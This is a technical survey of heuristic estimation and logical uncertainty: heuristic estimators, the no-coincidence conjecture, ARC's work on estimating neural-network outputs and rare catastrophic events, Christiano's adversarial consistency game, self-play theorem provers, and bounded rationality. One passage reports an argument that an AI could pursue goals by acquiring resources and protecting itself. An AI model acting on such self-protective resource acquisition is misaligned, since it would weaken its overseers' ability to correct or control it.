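A formal standard would be a *heuristic estimator*. This is an efficient program that takes a mathematical expression and a set of arguments about it, and returns a best guess at the expression's value. A proof checker accepts a proof or stays silent, but a heuristic estimator always gives a number, even with no arguments at all. Christiano and colleagues want it to have six properties:

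- The estimate of a known constant is that constant.
- The estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y.
- For any proof that X is at least 0, there is an argument that keeps the estimate of X at or above 0, whatever other arguments accompany it.
- An irrelevant argument changes nothing.
- Repeating or reordering the arguments changes nothing.
- If the arguments give no reason to think X and Y are related, the estimate of XY is the product of their estimates.

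They knew of no estimator with all six properties, and the two about irrelevance and independence are still informal. One simple candidate fails. It takes arguments that each prove an upper or lower bound, and returns the midpoint of the best bounds. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, defined in ways so complicated that nobody can prove anything else about them. Exactly one of the four products AB, A(1−B), (1−A)B and (1−A)(1−B) equals 1. The estimator gives each of them one half, so its estimates add up to 2 instead of 1.

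Logical circuits are a better test because every step is explicit. The task is to estimate how often a circuit outputs 1 on random inputs. An obvious method treats the inputs of every gate as independent. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, the last gate outputs 1 when exactly one of two earlier gates does. The method gives each earlier gate a probability of 3/8, so its estimate for the circuit is 2 × 3/8 × 5/8 = 30/64, or about 0.47. But the earlier gates share an input and usually agree, so the true frequency is 2/8, or 0.25.

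Tracking correlations between gates reduces such errors. The team built an estimator that takes advice about which correlations to track as input, but its probability estimates were often below 0 or above 1. The problem is how to extend the presumption of independence to partial information about several quantities, and the team considers it the main obstacle to a formal theory.

Different arguments about the same quantity can also give conflicting estimates. Suppose each road in a network of one-way roads has a weight, and a trip's weight is the product of its roads' weights. We want to estimate the total weight of all round trips that visit every town once. One argument corrects a crude estimate using the roads out of each town, and another corrects it using the roads into each town. Suppose the crude estimate is 100, the first argument gives 50, and the second gives 80. If we assume the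 two corrections are independent, we can apply both and get 100 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 40. This works here, but nobody has a rule that merges every pair of arguments.

Adding arguments doesn't always make an estimate more accurate. In the twin-prime table, the correction for the prime 2 is valid, but it moves the estimate from about 1,900 too low to about 4,300 too high. Someone who wanted to mislead the estimator could stop at that correction. Christiano and colleagues expect that someone searching for misleading arguments will usually find some, as Demski's troll does with theorems.

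*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds the requirement that an estimator's errors should not be predictable from the arguments it has been given. If those arguments imply that its estimate of the number of twin primes is too low, the estimate should have been higher. The condition on Kosoy's estimators is similar, but there the errors must be unpredictable from anything a fast program can compute.

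### Whether every coincidence has a reason

Heuristic estimators would be reliable only if good arguments exist for them to use. The absence of positive integer solutions to a³ + b³ = c³ looks like a mild coincidence until one finds the formula behind it. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has suggested that an outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. The *no-coincidence principle* applies this idea to estimators. As *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* puts it, every mathematical expression has a heuristic argument that can adequately explain it.

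It is hard to test while "reason" and "outrageous" remain vague. In 2025 Eric Neyman proposed a precise version, the computational no-coincidence conjecture, which concerns reversible circuits. These circuits take 3n bits as input, output 3n bits, and never give two inputs the same output. A circuit is called special if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

A random circuit with enough gates is extremely unlikely to be special. When n is 10, there are 2^20 inputs that end in ten zeros, and each has about a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros, so we should expect about 1,024 matches. If the outputs behave independently, the chance of no matches, which would make the circuit special, is about e^(−1024), or 10^(−445).

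The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time checker that takes a circuit and a piece of advice as input. For every special circuit, some advice of polynomial length makes the checker accept, and for at least 99% of random circuits, no advice does. The advice only has to identify some structure that random circuits almost never have, even if this doesn't prove that the circuit is special.

A circuit can be special by pure luck, with no structure that explains it, but the chance is so small that such circuits are likely to exist only when the number of gates is close to exponential in n. For circuits that large, a checker that runs in time polynomial in the circuit's size can try all 2^(2n) relevant inputs, so it needs no advice.

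A more serious difficulty is that the advice may exist but be impossible to find, and the conjecture does not cover finding it. Someone could design a special circuit and then scramble it so thoroughly that the design is unrecognisable. The designer could explain the coincidence, but a person who has only the scrambled circuit might never find the explanation.

Nobody is likely to settle the conjecture soon. If every true statement of the form "no input does this" had a short proof, that proof could serve as the advice, and the conjecture would be true. Most complexity theorists doubt that such proofs always exist, but refuting the conjecture would require proving that they don't, which would also prove that P ≠ NP. John Dunbar and Scott Aaronson have since proposed wide random neural networks as an alternative to reversible circuits.

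### Competing with sampling

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit where Christiano and his co-authors developed heuristic estimators, has since adopted a more measurable goal. It aims to estimate a neural network's average output from the network's structure, at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same amount of computation.

The practical motive is to estimate the probability of rare events. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) considers how to estimate how often a program labels a network's outputs as catastrophic. Suppose it does so exactly when three independent conditions hold, each with probability one in a million. The answer is 10^(−18), and a sampler would need about 10^18 runs to see one case. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate each probability separately with a million or so runs and multiply the results.

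The *matching sampling principle* is the general claim. For every type of network there should be an estimator, and for every setting of the network's parameters a short explanation of its structure, such that the estimator:

- takes at most a constant times as long as 1/ε² runs of the network,
- has a squared error of at most ε² times the variance of the network's output, which is what 1/ε² random samples would give, and
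- is "mechanistic", meaning that it deduces its estimate from the structure.

For an output that is 0 or 1 about equally often, ε = 0.01 allows 10,000 runs, which give a typical error of 0.005. A short explanation could meet the second condition by just stating the answer. The full version prevents this by giving the network an additional random input, the context, and requiring accuracy on average over all contexts, which have too many answers for a short explanation to list.

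The Alignment Research Center has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but it illustrates the idea with an example. Suppose we have an argument that a network's average output is 0, then run the network on a hundred of its 2^n possible inputs and get 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate close to 1. A mechanistic estimate should be 100/2^n, because the runs establish only those hundred outputs and give no structural reason to extend the pattern to other inputs.

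On its own, this estimate is worse than the sampler's. The Alignment Research Center defends it with the no-coincidence idea. If the network always outputs 1, a short explanation of that fact should exist, and an estimator given the explanation will answer correctly. This defence works only if the explanation can be found, so a second version of the principle, also a conjecture, requires a procedure that finds it while the network trains, in at most a constant times the training time.

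The principle requires the estimator only to match sampling, because some behaviour has no structure to exploit. If a circuit's output depends on ten of its input bits in no discernible pattern, the estimator has to run all 1,024 cases to learn that 49% of them give 1. With time for only 512 runs, it can do at best slightly better than a sampler. The Alignment Research Center hopes for a large advantage over sampling on trained networks, which presumably have much more structure.

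By late 2025, its researchers had mechanistic methods that compete with sampling on several problems involving random objects. The problems include estimating the size of the region where randomly chosen half-spaces overlap, how often a random logical formula is true, and the permanent of a random matrix.

The most detailed results are for multilayer perceptrons, networks in which each layer multiplies its inputs by a table of weights and then applies a simple non-linear function to each result. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the average output of one particular network with random weights over normally distributed inputs, without running any inputs through it.

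Their method, cumulant propagation, tracks the distribution of values from layer to layer through its *cumulants*. First-order cumulants are the means, second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances, and higher cumulants measure departures from a normal distribution. In a network of width 256 with their choice of weights, each value entering the first non-linear step is normal with a variance of about 2. The usual non-linear function, ReLU, replaces negative values with 0, so the mean afterwards is √2/√(2π), or about 0.56. The method calculates this mean from a formula instead of thousands of runs. After the first layer the values are only approximately normal, and the higher cumulants correct for the difference.

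For a network of width n with a fixed number of layers, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a squared error of ε². Wu and colleagues prove that their basic algorithm matches this, and that a version with a more compact summary takes time proportional to n/ε². The result for the faster version holds when the required squared error is at most about 1/n². Both theorems assume that the network's non-linear functions are polynomials, and both concern the average over random weights as the width grows.

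Experiments with ReLU networks of width 256 and four hidden layers agree with the theory. Averaged over five random seeds, the best algorithms had a lower mean squared error than sampling for the same number of arithmetic operations, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. This held for computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude.

The method works less well on deeper networks. Wu and colleagues conjecture that with cumulants up to order K and L hidden layers, the squared error relative to the output's variance is at most a constant times (L/n)^K. With K = 3, doubling the number of layers multiplies this bound by eight, and when L approaches n the bound is almost uninformative.

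The method also has to process every layer, so it takes at least about as much computation as one run of the network. It saves time when the goal is an average over many inputs, but not when the target is too slow to run even once. Propagating estimates through the naive Fibonacci recursion call by call, for example, would take as many steps as the recursion itself. An estimate for such a target has to skip most of the computation, as the argument about twin primes does.

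Rare events make the comparison with sampling harder to interpret. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* uses the example of a combination lock to show that a guess of zero has a tiny squared error. If one combination in a million opens the lock, guessing a probability of zero gives a squared error of 10^(−12). A sampler with N tries has an expected squared error of about 10^(−6)/N, so it needs a million tries to equal the guess. An estimator can therefore match the squared error of up to a million samples without learning anything about the lock. Squared error also barely separates a probability of one in a million from one of 10^(−18), although that difference is what matters for preventing catastrophes.

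Wu and colleagues also tested their algorithms on the tails of the output distribution, and found that the algorithms' advantage over sampling grew as the event became rarer. Evidence from trained networks is more mixed. In his talk *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton describes earlier work on rare outputs of small language models, in which methods that use a network's internals beat naive sampling. But extrapolating from the models' internal values did worse than importance sampling, which searches for inputs that make the rare output likely and then corrects for the search.

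Wu and colleagues have so far used their estimates to train networks only in simple settings, such as teaching one network to imitate a random network of a different width. The Alignment Research Center has launched a public contest with the company AIcrowd to improve on its algorithms for networks with random weights.

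## Pursuing a goal that can be neither observed nor computed

Reinforcement learning improves a program by rewarding choices that turn out well, so someone has to be able to observe or compute the reward. In an essay on Arbital, Christiano considers what to do when nobody can. Let f be a program that takes two strings of bits, x and y, and prints 0 or 1. Given x, the task is to find a y for which f(x,y)=1. A learner can try a y, run f and use the output as its reward, but only if f is fast enough to run. Otherwise the learner gets no reward and can't tell a good y from a bad one, even after choosing it.

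A learner that assigned good probabilities to statements of the form "f(x,y)=1" could pick the y with the highest probability, so the problem is closely related to estimating outputs. Christiano knew of no reasonable algorithm for it. He wanted a learner to be able to apply whatever ability it shows in pursuing ordinary rewards to logical goals as well. For example, if a learner can argue persuasively for a theorem to win a prize, the same techniques should be able to produce a system that gives the theorem a high probability.

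Christiano did not expect hand-built logical systems to achieve this. Logic is a precise language for stating the goal, but it is often a poor way to store knowledge. Someone who learns the order of 100 runners in a race will remember one list, not 4,950 separate facts about who beat whom. He wanted learners to find such representations themselves, and he expected systems that rely on hand-coded rules of inference to keep falling behind. As discussed earlier, training on easy sentences and hoping for good answers on hard ones has the weakness that nobody can check the hard answers.

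### A game of finding inconsistencies

Christiano's tentative proposal trains two learners against each other. The first, P, assigns probabilities to sentences. The second, A, earns a reward for exposing inconsistencies in those probabilities. The sentences may contain variables but not "for every" or "there is", and a sentence with a variable n in it counts as a claim about every n. A can make four kinds of challenge:

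- **Splitting into cases.** For any φ and ψ, P(φ) should equal P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ).
- **Substitution.** If φ contains a variable, and φ′ is the same sentence with a particular term in the variable's place, then P(φ and φ′) should equal P(φ), because the general claim already includes the particular one.
- **Obvious equivalence.** Sentences that are obviously equivalent, such as "φ and ψ" and "ψ and φ", should have the same probability. Christiano leaves "obviously" undefined.
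- **Known observations.** A fact that the system has observed should have probability 1.

In each round, A picks a challenge and P assigns a probability to each sentence in it. P judges each sentence separately, so it can't adjust one answer to fit another. If the answers are inconsistent, P receives a penalty that depends on how far they are from the nearest consistent set, and A gains. None of these steps requires running f.

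If A asked only about observations, the game would be ordinary supervised learning. The other challenges let A extend P's knowledge to sentences that nobody has observed. Suppose the observations include the definition of the Fibonacci numbers, and let S(n) be the true statement of the last digits of F(n) and F(n+1). S(39) is the statement that these digits are 6 and 5, and S(40) is the statement that they are 5 and 1. Suppose P assigns probability 0.95 to S(39) but only 0.30 to S(40).

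A first substitutes 39 into the addition rule, which shows that S(39) implies S(40), so "S(39) and not S(40)" must have probability 0. Splitting S(39) into cases then requires "S(39) and S(40)" to have probability 0.95, the same as S(39). Splitting S(40) into cases requires S(40) to be at least that probable, so P is penalized. P could avoid this penalty by lowering the probability of S(39), but then the same challenge applies to S(38) and S(39), and so on back to S(0), which the definition fixes at probability 1. To avoid every such penalty, P has to give probability 1 to every statement in the chain, including S(1000), which contains the answer 5.

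Small errors can accumulate. If each probability can be 0.0001 lower than the previous one without anyone noticing, S(1000) can be as low as 0.9.

A chain like this needs about as many links as the computation has steps. This one has a thousand because it follows the efficient loop instead of the naive recursion. A can also force P to accept a shortcut. Applying the addition rule 59 times with n left as a variable shows that F(n+60) = F(59)·F(n) + F(60)·F(n+1). Since F(59) ends in 1 and F(60) ends in 0, F(n+60) ends in the same digit as F(n). Then 16 substitutions lead from F(1000) to F(40), and 39 additions give its last digit, for a total of 114 steps. If the target program has no shortcut, forcing the answer takes at least about as much computation as running the program. In that case, the game can help only if what P learns from the challenges also improves its answers to questions A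 hasn't asked.

### Induction by binary search

The four challenges don't include mathematical induction, the rule that a claim holds for every whole number if it holds for 0 and each case implies the next. Christiano shows that A can enforce it anyway. Let I be the claim that φ(n) implies φ(n+1) for every n. Suppose P gives I a high probability and, assuming I, gives φ(0) a probability of 0.95 but φ(1,000,000) only 0.05.

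A asks for the probability of φ(500,000), again assuming I. If P answers 0.90, most of the fall in probability happens in the upper half, so A asks about φ(750,000) next. Each answer halves the range, and after about twenty questions A has two neighbouring numbers, n and n+1, where φ(n) is more probable than φ(n+1). But under I, φ(n) implies φ(n+1), so P's answers are inconsistent.

P can make the contradiction very small by spreading the fall evenly over the million steps, so that each step drops by only 0.0000009. Christiano says that a cleverer strategy limits this loss. For example, A can establish longer jumps first. If φ(n) always implies φ(n+1), then it always implies φ(n+2), then φ(n+4), and so on. After 19 doublings A has jumps of up to 524,288, and seven of the jumps add up to exactly a million. The whole argument takes fewer than 30 steps, so at least one of them must contain an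 error of 0.03 or more.

### Irrelevant questions and a weak referee

Christiano thinks the scheme is useless unless someone can make A ask relevant questions. No computable function is coherent, so P will always have inconsistencies that A can find. A could spend forever correcting P's beliefs about the digits of √2 while P's beliefs about f did not improve. P is only guaranteed to become consistent on the kinds of question A prefers.

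Christiano suggests some remedies but has no principled argument for any of them. One is to multiply A's reward for a question by how much P learns from the answer about the sentence of interest, but P's own beliefs determine this quantity. If P wrongly treats f and a fast equivalent program as unrelated, A gets no reward for asking about the fast program, although those questions would help most. Benson-Tilsen's measure of how informative one computation is about another has the same weakness. Christiano also considers training a separate function to score relevance, or rewarding A for errors in short sentences. The latter would make P account for every argument that uses only short sentences, including irrelevant ones.

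The other problem is that the referee recognises only the four kinds of inconsistency. Suppose P assigns probability 0.9 to the 10^100th digit of π being a 7, and splits the remaining 0.1 among the other nine digits. Any mathematician would object, but A can't show that P is wrong without computing the digit. Even if P and A both learn that remote digits of π look random, P has no incentive to use this in its answers. Induction happens to follow from the four challenges, but Christiano doubts that other useful principles do.

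Human judges could accept a wider range of arguments, but a powerful A would then have an incentive to manipulate them. The judges would also have to weigh partial inconsistencies against each other, whereas a logical contradiction is either there or not. Christiano considers this a less obvious obstacle than relevance but perhaps a more fundamental one.

### Theorem provers that write their own exercises

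In his essay, Christiano attributed the lack of practical work partly to learning methods being too weak, and he guessed that this was already changing. By 2026, researchers were training language models to prove theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Some of these systems resemble his game, because one model invents problems for another to solve.

*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) starts from a fixed set of hard theorems. For each unsolved theorem, a Conjecturer writes a new problem that should help a Solver prove it, and a Guide scores the problem's quality. The main experiment generated more than six billion tokens and went through the hard theorems over 230 times. Without the Guide, or without seeing the unsolved theorems, the Conjecturer began to produce degenerate problems that didn't help the Solver. So Christiano's worry about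 relevance was justified, even with much stronger learners than he had.

Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, study the same tendency to produce problems that are complicated but not fundamental. They model theorems as points in a network and prove that, if the network is well connected, a conjecturer that moves through it at random is enough to make the set of proved theorems grow exponentially. They also propose a way to measure and increase the diversity of the problems.

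*CompassPlay* (2026) keeps the problems relevant in another way. It rewards a problem if training on it would change the solver in the same direction as training on a verified proof of a theorem the solver has already solved. The experiment compares this reward with several alternatives on 3,323 theorems, but it ran each method only once, so small differences could be due to chance.

All these systems learn from a reward they can compute, such as whether Lean accepts a proof. Christiano's problem has no such reward. If some y has a short proof that f(x,y)=1, a good prover may find both the y and the proof, however slow f is. If no such proof exists, the prover never gets a reward. Better provers therefore let a machine pursue more goals by ordinary learning, but they don't provide a way to pursue the rest.

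### Goals defined by a deliberation that nobody can run

Christiano's interest in such goals comes from the problem of telling an AI system what people want. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) proposed defining the goal as the output of an enormous computation. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for specifying a goal through a process that would determine it. Christiano did not claim to have solved the control problem, but he thought this was the first precise goal that was "not terrible", meaning that pursuing it without restrictions would not obviously lead to disaster.

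*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) describes a proposal to make a mathematical model of a human brain, place it in a simulated environment, and let it reflect for centuries on what is good. The AI's goal would be whatever utility function the simulated person arrives at. The essay compares this to defining a number as "the number of primes less than 2^(2^100)", which is easy to state but hard to compute exactly.

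The comparison makes the task look easier than it is, because the prime number theorem gives that count of primes to about thirty significant figures, while no theorem predicts what a person would conclude after centuries of thought. The essay itself raises the objection that the conclusion could depend on details of the model, such as whether the simulated person ever gets hungry. An AI that strongly optimised a slightly wrong utility function might also act very differently from one that optimised the right function.

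The AI would only have to reason about the deliberation's likely result, without running it. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* applies this idea to individual actions, defining an action's value as how good the person would judge it to be after idealised reflection. Christiano argues that the reflection only needs to be as wise as the AI, since consequences the AI can't foresee can't guide its choice. He expects an AI that is uncertain about the verdict to behave sensibly in the meantime. It could, for example, avoid irreversible actions that might later be judged bad.

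This requires reasonable probabilities for the verdict, and Kosoy doubted that anyone could build a system that has them. Her optimal estimators need an advice string unless the function has a fast sampler, and she saw no structure in Christiano's simulation that would provide such a sampler. Producing the advice may take as much computation as the function itself, in which case the AI could be fast, but its builders would first have to do something as hard as running the deliberation. Guarantees about polynomial time don't help either, because a program that takes n² steps plus an astronomically large constant still counts as polynomial.

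Christiano replied that people can pursue abstractly defined goals to the best of their ability, and that an AI would not need optimal estimates of the final verdict if it was good at intermediate tasks such as acquiring resources and protecting itself. Kosoy answered that human intuition about formal statements comes from experience with proofs, so it should be reliable only for statements with short proofs or refutations.

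Even an optimal estimator may not be good enough for choosing actions. Suppose that 100 of a million possible values of y make f(x,y)=1, and that an estimator rates all of them above 0.9, along with one in a thousand of the others. It is wrong about only 0.1% of the candidates, but a y picked at random from those rated above 0.9 has only about a 9% chance of being right. When Christiano pointed out the difference between predicting f and maximising it, Kosoy agreed and proposed a stronger condition, which requires a sampler that can produce a random x and then score the y that the learner proposes. For example, someone who has multiplied two secret primes can immediately grade an answer about the smaller one. Such a sampler provides a reward for training, but only for questions that it can generate.

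Christiano later changed the definition so that it relied on questions about people and the near future that a capable AI should be able to answer easily. It no longer required the AI to know mathematical facts far too complicated for anyone to derive.

### Hypotheses that have to keep their promises

Another way to act under logical uncertainty is to rely on rewards the agent actually receives. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) consider an agent that can choose either a certain reward of 0.6 or a reward equal to the 10^100th binary digit of π. The only strategy standard decision theory supports is to compute the digit and take the second option if it is a 1. If the agent can't compute the digit or predict it better than chance, it should take the 0.6, and their theory is meant to explain why.

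Their agent faces a long series of decisions. In each round it chooses an option, states an estimate of its reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It never learns what the other options would have paid. A *hypothesis* is a fast program that recommends an option in each round and promises a certain reward for taking it. The agent is a *boundedly rational inductive agent* if it meets two conditions:

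- In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent has to test the hypothesis by following its recommendations. In the rounds in which the agent rejects it, the hypothesis's record (the rewards received in tests so far, minus the rewards it promised) has to fall without limit.

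So the agent can ignore an attractive promise only if it has growing evidence that the hypothesis breaks its promises.

Suppose that in round t the agent chooses between a known amount, x, and the 2^t-th binary digit of π. One hypothesis always recommends the known amount and promises exactly x. Its record stays at 0, so the agent can reject it only finitely often, and the agent's estimate must eventually be at least x. Another hypothesis recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the digits behave like coin flips, it earns 0.5 on average when tested, so its record rises by about 0.01 per test and the agent can't keep rejecting it. The same holds for any promise below 0.5, so the estimate must approach at least the larger of x and 1/2. Since the agent can't overestimate, it must also earn that much, which requires choosing the digit when x is below 1/2 and the known amount when x is above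 1/2, in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds.

An auction produces such an agent. In each round the hypotheses bid for the right to choose, and none can bid more than its wealth. The winner pays what it promised and keeps the reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, such as 1/(t·i²) for hypothesis i in round t. Over a million rounds, the first hypothesis receives about 14.4. If it keeps promising 0.9 for a digit worth 0.5 on average, it loses 0.4 each time it wins, so it can afford only about 36 tests. The allowance never stops, so the tests continue too, but they become very rare. All the hypotheses together receive about 24 over the same million rounds, which limits the agent's average overestimate to 0.000024.

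Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a boundedly rational inductive agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers. They also prove that if some option's guaranteed payoff is easy to identify, the agent's average reward eventually matches or exceeds it. This holds even when the target program is the agent itself. Suppose one option pays 1/2, and the other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew every logical fact would know its own choice and would then prefer the other option, which is a contradiction. A boundedly rational inductive agent gets 0 whenever it takes the second option, so it learns to take the first.

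The theory doesn't cover how to behave in early rounds, and it requires someone to pay the rewards. In the π example, round 333 already concerns a digit beyond the 10^100th, so the bank couldn't work out what it owed. In Christiano's problem, no test of a y returns a result, so the records of the hypotheses never change and the agent learns nothing. The agent could still learn from rewards for related questions that somebody can settle, but it would then have to generalise from easy cases to hard ones.

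Christiano's game uses logical relations between sentences, so it can improve beliefs about f without a payoff for f. But it doesn't give the agent direct experience of how well its choices turn out. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether strengthening their conditions could also make the agent's estimates coherent in the limit.

### Deciding what to compute

A reasoner without the resources to run f may still be able to run a smaller computation, and has to decide whether doing so is worthwhile. In 1967, Savage raised this question about the resources that thinking uses. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) credits James Matheson and Good with independently proposing an answer in 1968, which is to choose computations by how much they can be expected to improve the final decision. Good later called a reasoner who does this perfectly "type II" rational. *Provably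 Bounded-Optimal Agents* contrasts this with "type I" rationality, which assumes that thinking uses no resources.

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the idea of the *value of computation* around 1990. Following them, *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines it as the expected improvement in the decision from doing the computation and then continuing in the best way, minus a penalty for all the computing involved. The reasoner should stop and act when no computation has a positive value.

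Suppose the choice is again between 0.6 and a binary digit of π that the reasoner thinks equally likely to be 0 or 1. Without computing anything, the reasoner takes the 0.6. If it computes the digit first, half the time it finds a 1 and receives a payoff of 1, and otherwise it takes the 0.6, for an average of 0.8. The computation is worth doing if the resources it uses are worth less than the 0.2 gain. A substitute program might guess the digit with the same accuracy whether the digit is 0 or 1. The reasoner then takes the digit only if the substitute prints 1 and is accurate enough.

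| Accuracy of the substitute | Average payoff after running it | Most it is worth paying |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.60 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| 90% | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 100% | 0.80 | 0.20 |

A substitute that is right 55% of the time provides some information, but it has no value on its own because the reasoner will take the 0.6 whatever the substitute outputs.

But judging each computation separately can be a mistake. Suppose two substitutes are each 60% accurate, with independent errors. Each has a value of zero in the table. However, there is a 0.26 probability that both print 1, and in that case the digit is a 1 with probability 0.69. Taking the digit in those cases raises the average payoff from 0.6 to 0.624. If each run reduces the payoff by 0.005, running the second substitute only when the first prints 1 reduces it by 0.0075 on average, so the pair is worth running.

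A rule that looks only one computation ahead often stops too early, but Hay and colleagues prove that whenever it recommends computing, so does the best possible rule. They also prove that the best rule's expected number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. Here that limit is 0.2/0.005, or 40. The actual number can exceed it, because results for and against an option may keep cancelling out, but a very long run is unlikely.

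Finding the best rule also takes computation. In one simple case, the reasoner compares a known payoff with an option whose unknown success rate it can estimate by simulation. Hay and colleagues can find the best rule for this case in time proportional to 1/c², where c is the penalty for running one simulation. Halving this penalty therefore makes the planning take about four times as long. If the reasoner tried to plan the planning, it would face the same problem. Russell and his colleagues later proposed leaving the problem to the designer, who looks for the best program among those the machine can run. As Oesterheld and colleagues observe, finding that program is generally hard.

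These calculations also need probabilities for the results of unfinished computations, and such probabilities can't satisfy the usual axioms. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes Russell and Wefald on this point, and notes that later attempts to axiomatise bounded rationality still model unfinished computations with ordinary probability. The method is still a useful guide, and *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) uses it to decide how much a software agent should reason, use tools and check results. The paper adds that some of these steps are not pure computation, since a tool may click buttons as well as return information.

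The value of a computation also depends on whether the reasoner is right about its accuracy. Suppose a reasoner pays 0.10 to run a substitute that it believes is 90% accurate but that is right only half the time. Its average payoff is 0.55, or 0.45 after the cost, when it could have had 0.6 without paying anything. A few dozen rounds should reveal the mistake if the reasoner receives payoffs based on the actual digits, but if no one ever computes those digits, it can go on paying for the substitute indefinitely.
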